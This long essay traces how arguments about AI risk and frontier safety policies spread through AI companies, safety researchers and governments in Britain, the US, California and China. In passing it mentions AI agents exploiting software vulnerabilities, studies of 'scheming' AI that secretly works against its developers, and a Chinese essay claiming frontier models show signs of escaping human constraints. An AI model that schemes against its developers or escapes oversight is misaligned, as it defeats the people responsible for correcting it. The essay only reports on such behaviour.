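In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories are not a random sample, but they are working developers, whom academic surveys mostly miss.

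Some of them explained why they had signed. Stephanie Chan wrote that after a decade in AI, the speed of progress still surprised her, but she also mentioned the prominent leaders who had supported being able to slow down. Dawn Song pointed to her own team's tests, in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wanted to help establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate.

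Chan's second reason is endorsement. Schulman's is more unusual. A developer who already agrees may still keep quiet until they can see that a thousand others agree too. But Song's reason and Chan's first don't depend on an intermediary. Developers can see for themselves what their systems do, whereas the voters in earlier studies had to rely on the media and other people for most political news. A rise in concern between 2024 and 2026 may therefore be due more to what developers saw their models do than to anyone's advocacy.

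### How people enter safety work

People who make a career of AI safety are a smaller group, and many of the early ones seem to have come to it through reading. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writings helped shape their decision to join the field. Those writings include essays on existential risk and a very long work of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Tallinn and some other early funders and founders also started by reading.

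Nobody seems to have counted how many people entered the field this way. The evidence is recollections from people who stayed and did well, so it leaves out anyone who read the same essays and went into another field. It also doesn't show who recommended the essays, and a friend who sent a link would count as an intermediary.

Personal contacts help people get positions. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Newcomers can now also apply to training programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with experienced mentors. Its applications have grown about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is almost as low as Harvard's. A MATS mentor may strongly influence what a newcomer works on, but the newcomer decided that AI safety was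 worth applying for before they met. People in this group often seem to get safety ideas from reading and then get into the field through people.

### The spread of frontier safety policies

Practices are easier to trace than beliefs because companies date their policies. Since 2023, most leading AI companies have adopted policies that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. A company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests its models for that ability as they improve. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have protections in place before releasing it, such as better security against theft. For the most dangerous abilities, it may also have to stop development.

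Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different names for much the same structure. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that all three companies also name the bodies that make decisions and specify the documentation required.

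METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed the general idea in 2023. It was then called ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center. The practice spread quickly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 September 2023 | METR publishes its proposal for such policies in general |
| 27 October 2023 | The British government recommends "responsible capability scaling" to AI companies, days before its summit at Bletchley Park |
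| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI publishes a draft, around the time of the Paris summit |
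| 2 August 2025 | EU obligations for the most capable general-purpose models start to apply; an official code of practice includes a safety framework |
| 1 January 2026 | A Californian law, SB 53, takes effect and obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it |

The companies have also rewritten their policies. OpenAI published a second full version in April 2025, Google DeepMind a third in September 2025 and Anthropic a third in February 2026. The policies have sometimes had practical consequences. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons capable of causing mass casualties.

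### Why did companies adopt them?

The design came from a small number of people. Anthropic's first policy credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it. Anthropic published a week before METR did, so the company must have learned about the idea from the people who developed it rather than from the published proposal. The idea therefore reached Anthropic directly, though trust probably helped.

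The people who wrote the proposal also had ties to AI developers. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers had come from frontier AI companies. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had worked at OpenAI, as had Anthropic's founders. He later became head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, had commented on Altman's drafts in 2015. He worked on the idea with METR and joined Anthropic in 2025. The people who wrote the proposal, vouched for it and adopted it had known each other for years, so it is hard to say who the intermediary was.

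Staff moving between companies could also have spread the practice. This would explain why Anthropic and OpenAI think alike in general, but the timing doesn't fit the policy's spread very well. The best-known move was from OpenAI to Anthropic, in 2020 and 2021, whereas the policy appeared at Anthropic first and at OpenAI three months later. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic in May 2024, when both companies already had a policy. Former colleagues may well have talked to each other, but OpenAI's staff could also have read Anthropic's policy online.

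Competition explains why companies weakened their safety policies better than why they adopted them. It might have encouraged adoption, because no company wants to look less responsible than its rivals to customers, recruits or regulators, and Anthropic has long hoped for such a "race to the top". A policy also demands little while its thresholds are far away. Once models get close to them, competition gives companies a reason to weaken the policy. Mengesha argues that companies underinvest in precautions because everyone shares the benefits while the company that slows down bears the burden, and points to a provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. OpenAI added a similar provision in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards, on the grounds that pausing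 might not help if less careful developers carried on.

Pressure from governments best explains the later adopters. Meta and xAI had few personal ties to METR, and Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed the existential risk argument. Yet both companies, like Microsoft and Amazon, published something in February 2025, when the promises they had made in Seoul or soon afterwards were due. Google DeepMind's framework had come out four days before the Seoul summit. A shared deadline would produce the same cluster as companies copying each other, so the order of adoption alone can't show copying of the kind Coleman's team inferred among the doctors.

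Despite the pressure, several companies that had signed in Seoul missed the deadline, and nobody could punish them for it. The EU and California have since made frameworks compulsory or close to it, though companies still largely choose their own thresholds. The US government has mostly relied on cooperation. An executive order by President Trump set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

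The most plausible account combines these explanations. A few authors designed the practice and brought it to a company they knew well, OpenAI followed within three months, and governments then took up the idea and pressed the rest of the industry to adopt it. The British recommendation used nearly the same name as Anthropic's policy. The idea did pass through intermediaries, but a government that sets a deadline is not much like a trusted personal contact. Meta could publish a framework without believing METR's arguments or trusting anyone who did.

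The same is true inside companies. An engineer at OpenAI has to run the required tests whether or not she has heard of instrumental convergence. A safety practice can therefore reach thousands of developers as an instruction from their employer, without persuading any of them. That may be another reason so many researchers accept the need for caution but can't reproduce the argument for it. Practices spread this way are also fragile, because people who don't know what a rule is for are less likely to object when a company relaxes it.

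### A closed circle?

If mainstream AI researchers don't know the arguments, part of the reason may be that safety researchers rarely publish where others would see them. Transformer sets out this criticism at length. Safety researchers have their own training programmes, funders and websites, and many post their findings on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's following. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, researchers first have to win significant trust from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Many of them also live with, date and socialise with each other in a few cities, mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety, so this criticism comes from fairly close to the circle.)

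Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how AI models work internally, compared academics' attitude towards the AI safety community to the suspicion they would feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore the existing literature and reinvent its methods. In 2025 a group of scientists made a more serious objection to studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers. They thought the small, overlapping set of authors behind most of these studies risked seeing what they expected, as researchers who taught sign language to apes had done about fifty years earlier. They still took the risk of scheming seriously, and wanted stronger evidence for that reason.

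Safety researchers reply that journals and conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Someone who expects AGI within two years will not want to spend much of that time on revisions. Peer review in computer science is also poor, partly because overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do the reviewing. Other machine learning researchers have similar complaints, and they too now post papers online first and find out about important work on social media.

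That is a good defence of skipping journals, but it doesn't explain why mainstream researchers don't read the work. A paper can go online in a day and still use familiar terms, cite earlier research and address people who are not already convinced. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has collected the reasons safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. The only reason that had much to do with speed was that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

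Secrecy at the companies is a separate problem. Around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish. One former OpenAI employee described a large review process involving policy, communications and legal staff, and said it affected which projects people were willing to start. A researcher who wants to share a worrying result may therefore be able to tell only colleagues and friends.

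A closed circle is a problem for the two-step flow because it has few members whom outsiders already trust. Merton's cosmopolitans were useful to Rovere because they read about the wider world and still lived in the town. The equivalent in AI would be a respected machine learning professor who reads the safety literature and also reviews for NeurIPS. There used to be few such people, but Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and ICML, another leading machine learning conference, included a workshop on self-improving AI in its 2026 programme.

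## Who has carried AI risk arguments into governments?

Before 2023, few leading AI researchers had publicly warned about losing control of AI. That changed on 1 May 2023, when news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Much of modern AI rests on his research, and journalists often call him the "Godfather of AI".

Hinton was an unusually credible insider because he had given up his job and, according to Fortune (2023), still thought Google had acted responsibly, which made it hard to attribute his warning to money or a grudge. Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former diplomat Henry Kissinger had also raised alarms, but Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) reported that people paid particular attention to researchers inside the field.

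Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, changed his mind around the same time. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments, and in July he testified about the danger to a US Senate subcommittee.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio had a new argument. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had published the main points years earlier, and any government could have read them. Hinton and Bengio mostly added their endorsement, though a politician who had never heard of Bostrom may have first learned of the argument through the news about Hinton.

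### One sentence, many signatures

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ...", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories, along with AI professors from Chinese universities and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leader of Meta signed.

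This text is almost pure endorsement. It doesn't explain how or when AI might kill everyone, or what to do about it. That made it easy to sign, but it also meant readers learned little except who agreed.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, responded to it directly less than two weeks later by proposing steps towards global governance of AI (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). He said the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers who designed it" and that the world had to take them seriously. Fisher and Severini object that he treated the signatories' view as the view of experts in general, when experts disagreed about whether AGI would be dangerous and even whether it was coming.

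They also question how far technical expertise reaches. Knowing how current AI works doesn't tell anyone for certain what a future system will be like. Hinton himself has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and has put some of his own worry down to being "mildly depressed". A politician who defers to Hinton on this subject is therefore deferring partly to his mood. (That applies just as much to a politician who defers to a cheerful expert.)

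### Britain and the advisers in Downing Street

The British government reacted faster than most, and the order of events helps to show what the endorsements can and can't explain.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | The government announces a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million |
| 1 May | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
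| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

The extinction statement can't have introduced Sunak to the idea. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that he and the three chief executives had discussed "existential threats" six days earlier. The executives had worried about AI for years before building it, so they could both explain the argument to Sunak and vouch for it. Perrigo's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025) places the meeting in the wake of ChatGPT's highly successful release six months before. Without ChatGPT, a prime minister probably would not have spent an afternoon with three AI executives.

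The statement may still have made the summit easier to propose. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit, just after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the statement. Sunak quoted it in a speech that October. But politicians quote experts both to explain how they made decisions and to justify decisions they had already made, so the speech is better evidence that the statement was useful to him than that it changed his mind.

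The people who handled AI risk in government day to day came from politics and business, not AI research. Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's adviser on AI, had been a political adviser in the Department for Education. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* profile credits him with leading the work on Bletchley and on the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models. Matt Clifford, who advised on the taskforce, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology firms. Hogarth was an investor who had called in the *Financial Times* that April for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

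In Katz's terms, these men mattered more for their contacts than for their knowledge. They could act on a concern by securing a budget, drawing up a guest list and advertising a job, which few scientists could have done.

They also changed the argument as they passed it on. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported that Clifford said in June 2023 that people needed to know how to control AI models "because right now we don't". But he emphasized nearer dangers, such as weapons, most. According to Verdict, he called these "actually pretty scary" and put the idea that AI would overtake human intelligence within two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum". His position is much milder than Yudkowsky's and probably easier for a cabinet to act on.

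Critics worried about how close the advisers were to the industry. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, pointed out that Hassabis and Suleyman of DeepMind had invested in Clifford's company in 2017. That investment shows they had a connection, but it isn't evidence that Clifford gave bad advice six years later. In *Outside the system* (2023), Byline Times asked whether public money might serve private interests. It also reported the government's position that Hogarth was responsible for identifying and addressing his own conflicts of interest, which offers little reassurance.

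### What Bletchley produced

Two weeks before the summit, Sunak was pressing other governments to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch (2023) in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. He largely succeeded. Twenty-eight countries sent representatives, and the declaration they agreed on warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*. The United States and China both signed it.

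The summit had modest practical results. Sunak announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their models, though Perrigo (2023) wrote in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* that the details were light. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still its chair, and Bengio agreed to lead its first report, according to IET.

Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* credited Sunak with trying to lead, but noted complaints about a narrow guest list and a gloomy focus on hypothetical risks. The government had also chosen which experts to listen to. Shortly before the summit, The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that ministers had dismissed eight experts who had once been expected to scrutinise how public bodies use algorithms. They belonged to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a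 body that AI researchers and their allies had campaigned to create a few years earlier.

The experts' standing can't fully explain the policy, because Sunak's government had two groups of experts available and preferred one. It may have preferred that group because its subject made Britain look important, or because its warnings seemed more urgent after ChatGPT.

The institute has outlasted the people who set it up. De Zoete left in July 2024, when Sunak lost power. Clifford went on to write a plan for the new Labour government on how Britain could make more use of AI, which shows that an adviser can promote more than one idea. Labour renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025 but kept it, an example of the lasting influence Haas described.

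### Washington in 2023

Senators had plenty of access to people with views on AI. In the autumn of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg came to the first. The eighth was about extreme risks, and the guests included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who thinks fears of extinction are badly overblown, was also a guest.

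Schumer gave MIRI a direct route to the Senate, but it doesn't seem to have achieved much. In its May 2024 plan, Schumer's group called for $32 billion a year for AI research and development and mostly left catastrophic risk for committees to consider.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that, among other things, required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. One of his aides later told a reporter that Biden had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. If so, concern about AI risk reached him at least partly through popular film.

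The wording came partly from a more conventional source, RAND, a large think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Most of what is publicly known about RAND's role comes from opponents, above all a September 2024 letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. In it, Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, demanded that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, explain that role. Cruz believed the Biden administration was using AI safety as a pretext for policing speech.

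Cruz had two main pieces of evidence on RAND's role:

- Matheny had acknowledged that RAND assisted with the order. A spokesperson then described this as initial recommendations for some provisions, while press reports described substantial written drafts, especially for the section on safety.
- The order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee that September.

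The second point is weaker than it sounds. Biden signed the order less than six weeks after Alstott testified, so Alstott may have been recommending measures that officials were already drafting, perhaps with RAND's help. But no one seriously disputes that RAND contributed to the text. It supplied both the ideas and the access, and its reputation gave the ideas some authority. Matheny had also worked in Biden's White House before he joined RAND, so he already knew people there.

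### Who paid?

Cruz was also interested in RAND's money. In 2023 it received about $16 million for work on AI and other emerging technologies from Open Philanthropy, a funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who has also invested in Anthropic. (Cruz called it the charitable arm of the AI companies, which is wrong.)

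Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) gives more detail on the largest gift, of $10.5 million. Matheny could spend it as he saw fit, and put it towards a training programme in technology policy, a graduate school, research on China and a fund for research useful to policymakers. Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI who had read Altman's drafts in 2015, recommended the gift. It came in the same month as the executive order, so it can't have paid for much of the drafting, though an earlier gift that April could have.

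Matheny was also one of the trustees who oversee Anthropic when Biden signed the order. He stepped down that December to avoid conflicts of interest, so Cruz was out of date when he listed Matheny as a trustee. Still, someone outside this group would understandably be uneasy that the same few people and organisations turn up as authors, funders, advisers and companies.

Open Philanthropy also funds the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people who know about AI in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Matheny sat on Horizon's board, and some of its fellows worked at RAND. A fellow in a senator's office can describe an argument to the senator, endorse it, and schedule a meeting with its author.

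### Capture or expertise?

Critics on both left and right describe this as capture. In 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor then advising the White House on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of spending "propaganda money" on a global campaign about AI doom. According to Fortune (2025), he cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits.

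Sacks's figures don't support his conclusion. The same polling found about 40 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands, where American philanthropists have spent far less. Most people in rich Western countries were less enthusiastic about AI.

AlgorithmWatch, which studies the effects of algorithms on society, objects more carefully. It takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that the movements most concerned with them get a disproportionate share of resources, partly because their ideas suit Silicon Valley. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* objected to Paul Christiano's job at the US government's AI Safety Institute because he thinks there is a substantial chance of catastrophe once AI reaches human level. That view is an odd reason to disqualify someone from testing AI for dangers, though it would be a good reason to also employ some people who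 disagree with him.

Defenders answer that government lacked people who understood AI, and somebody had to supply them. Allies of both Biden and Trump hold this view. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argues that the government was "dangerously behind" and lacked the staff and technical capacity to anticipate foreseeable trends. It calls on Congress to give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Trump administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute. In Britain, a PoliticsHome article published before the Bletchley summit made much the same case for the taskforce.

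Both sides could be right. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it has relied on outsiders for technical advice since. But if the donors most willing to pay for that advice are worried about extinction, legislators will hear about extinction more often than they would from advisers chosen some other way. The obvious remedy is for governments to pay for their own experts, which both the British taskforce and the America First proposal would do.

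Nobody seems to have measured how much influence the fellows had. A good study would compare similar congressional offices with and without a fellow, much as Zelizer compared legislators with and without research. Until then, "captured Washington" and "filled a gap" are both guesses about the fellows' influence, based on evidence that they had access.

### The pushback of 2024

Opponents of these arguments also built a network. In 2024 IBM and Meta led a loose lobbying campaign that also involved Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. They told legislators that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would let China take the lead from America.

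Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was well placed to carry this message. He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and chaired the House of Representatives' task force on AI, so he was the sort of colleague from whom other members take cues on the subject. In April 2024 he opposed requiring licences for advanced models and said his colleagues had become more realistic about what AI could do. Lobbying had gone on for months by then, but Obernolte had his own views on technology and may not have needed much persuading.

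The change in Ted Lieu, the Democrat who led the task force with him, is more informative. Lieu had studied computer science and wrote in January 2023 that AI freaked him out. A year later he was still willing to believe that advanced models were frightening, but he wanted to know what specific harm a law was supposed to prevent. He hadn't rejected the experts, but he had found that he couldn't work out from their endorsement what to put in a bill.

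This is a weakness of relying on famous names. The extinction statement attracted so many signatures partly because it left out the details, which Lieu needed. One researcher who could explain a plausible accident and how a rule would prevent it would probably have helped a legislator in his position more than another hundred signatures.

### A vice-president reads a scenario

At the next big AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists avoiding excessive regulation among his four priorities. He seemed unlikely to be persuaded by people worried about AI.

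That April, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting at OpenAI and had resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. Scott Alexander was the blogger who had criticised OpenAI's openness in 2015. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would plausibly come next, and gave it two endings, a slowdown and a race. They presented it as a forecast, not a recommendation.

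In May, Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Vance said he hadn't listened to Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), which Douthat had published only days before.

Vance is the clearest known case of a very senior politician getting an AI risk argument by reading it himself. Somebody may have sent or recommended the scenario to him, and he may have taken it more seriously because Kokotajlo was a former insider. But there is no sign that he waited for Hinton or anyone else to explain it to him.

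Its effect on his views is less clear. When asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. That could be progress, since he had barely been willing to discuss safety a few months earlier, or it could be a polite refusal. In Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias took the second view of the interview in general, and thought Vance had decided to be "pro" AI and was avoiding specific questions about its downsides. Vance had reassured listeners about jobs by pointing out that the number of bank tellers grew after cash machines arrived. That number has fallen by about half since 2007.

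The administration also did not change course soon afterwards. As late as May 2026, access was still working in the other direction. Fortune reported that month that technology billionaires had convinced Trump to back off an executive order on AI. He signed one on AI safety and cybersecurity soon after that, and a voluntary accord with AI companies in September. AI systems had changed a great deal by then, so there are better explanations for the order and the accord than Vance's reading.

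Within days of Trump's order, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan presented a draft bill that would require large frontier developers to write plans for dealing with risks before releasing new models, and to report serious safety incidents to CAISI. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the bill would also block state laws on developing AI models for three years, which the industry badly wanted. Two years after dismissing the more dramatic fears, Obernolte was proposing rules that safety advocates had been asking for, though the block on state laws means he had not simply come to share their views.

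The sequel to *AI 2027*, published by the same writers in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power more widely, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo, one of the writers, gained access to policymakers after publishing his ideas, and testified to senators in person that September (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

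### California and its rival experts

California is the best test of what happens when leading researchers disagree, because they disagreed publicly and the governor had to sign or veto a specific bill.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. If a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, the state's attorney general could have sued.

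Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it, and in a joint letter called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. More than a hundred current and former employees of frontier AI companies also supported it. LeCun opposed it because he considered fears of AI takeover unfounded. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose work on image recognition helped start the current AI boom, also opposed it, arguing that it would hurt university researchers, small companies and anyone building on openly available models.

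Each side accused the other of having interests at stake. Li had recently founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which was fighting the bill. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI models for safety. He gave up his stake after critics pointed out that the company might profit from the bill.

Legislators cited experts who supported their positions. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, cited Li when she came out against the bill. The state legislature still passed it by a wide margin. Two groups of distinguished scientists then gave Governor Gavin Newsom opposite advice, and most of the large AI companies asked him to veto the bill.

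He vetoed it in September 2024. He accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model used in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous. This stated reason didn't quite match either side's argument. We cannot know whether Li persuaded him, helped him justify a decision he would have made anyway, or did neither.

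On the same day, Newsom named his own experts, including Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. None of the group's leaders had campaigned for SB 1047. If a politician's choice of experts determined the advice he received, their report should have recommended very little.

In their final report, in June 2025, they accepted that powerful AI could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm without proper safeguards. They recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check those practices, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote his proposal around these ideas, and Newsom signed the new bill, SB 53, in September 2025.

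SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047. It requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to hire auditors, and it drops SB 1047's liability provisions. Most of these developers had already promised at Seoul to publish frameworks, and Anthropic endorsed the bill, which made it much easier to accept. Li's involvement probably helped as well, because an endorsement may be most persuasive when it comes from someone the audience expected to object, and nobody could call the report the work of "doomers".

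### China, from outside

Some Chinese scientists clearly have the standing to carry these arguments to the country's leaders:

- Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, has signed joint warnings about loss of control with Hinton and Bengio. In 2024 Xi Jinping wrote him a personal letter praising his work as a teacher.
- Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance.
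- Gao Wen of Peking University and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lectures when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held study sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025.

The meetings with Hinton and Bengio are a plausible channel for the argument, since Western researchers explain it there to Chinese colleagues whom the leadership already trusts. This would be two-step flow in almost its original form. Official language has also moved in the expected direction. In 2024 the party called for a system to oversee AI safety, and after the 2025 session Xi spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities.

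In November 2026 an essay on global AI governance in the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

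But outsiders can see very little of how the scientists might have influenced the essay. The party announces who lectured the Politburo, but not what they said about catastrophe, if anything. Xi's letter to Yao was about education. The party chooses its lecturers, so it could be inviting people who already say what it wants to hear. It also has its own reasons to dislike technology that nobody controls, and to sound responsible abroad when Washington is divided.

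The timing is also weak evidence of influence, because by November 2026 anyone in Beijing could read about American AI agents breaking into computer systems and might have drawn the same conclusion without Yao. In the other three cases, there are at least emails, meetings, letters and a veto message to debate. For China, the evidence points to possible intermediaries but doesn't show that any of them made a difference.

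### A panel instead of a famous name

The problem with relying on individual researchers, as California shows, is that each side can find some who support it. The International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned, is an attempt to avoid this by having a large panel summarise the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change.

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Bengio and his team of writers draft the text, and an advisory panel comments on it. Some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate the panel's members. Other advisers have included Hinton and Yao but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims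 about AI risk. Governments don't have to approve the text line by line, as they do with the UN climate panel's summaries, and it makes no policy recommendations.

In the 2025 edition, Bengio's team reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is much less quotable than the extinction statement, but it gives politicians an accurate picture of the disagreement that Guterres had glossed over.

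Officials have cited the International AI Safety Report. Ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit welcomed the interim version, and Newsom's experts drew on the 2025 edition. But citing a report does not show that it changed policy. The first full edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit, which was supposed to discuss it. Vance used his speech there to talk about opportunity. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) noted that policymakers in Paris moved away from existential risk. It approved of the shift, partly because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That argument has aged badly, but it was a respectable view at the time, and people still held it after a hundred experts had contributed to the report.

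The panel hasn't really replaced individuals, either. Its best-known member, Bengio, had already taken sides, and someone who distrusts him on SB 1047 has little reason to trust him as chair. The panel is better at conveying findings than at vouching for them, because a minister's adviser can look up what is known about a risk without having to decide whom to believe.

### How well did Belfield's account hold up?

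In 2020, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, judged that AI researchers were well placed to influence governments, and he could point to some successes. More than 8,000 people had signed the open letter on safe and beneficial AI that followed the 2015 Puerto Rico conference. A similar letter against autonomous weapons had 4,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers, and campaigners talked privately to diplomats at the UN negotiations on these weapons. A group of 52 experts had advised the European Commission, which planned to base its AI law on their work.

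Belfield expected access to decision-makers to continue, and it did. His warning that the "window of influence may be shrinking" as AI lost its novelty looked wrong for several years. ChatGPT made the subject new again, and researchers had more influence in 2023 than ever before, though Belfield had noted that jumps in capability, such as better language models, could keep creating new policy problems. Political conflict then followed roughly as he predicted, with Cruz's letter, Sacks's accusations and the fight over SB 1047.

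His forecast of better data has proved only partly right. Government institutes now test what models can do, which gives officials some data to discuss, but not the data that matter most for loss of control.

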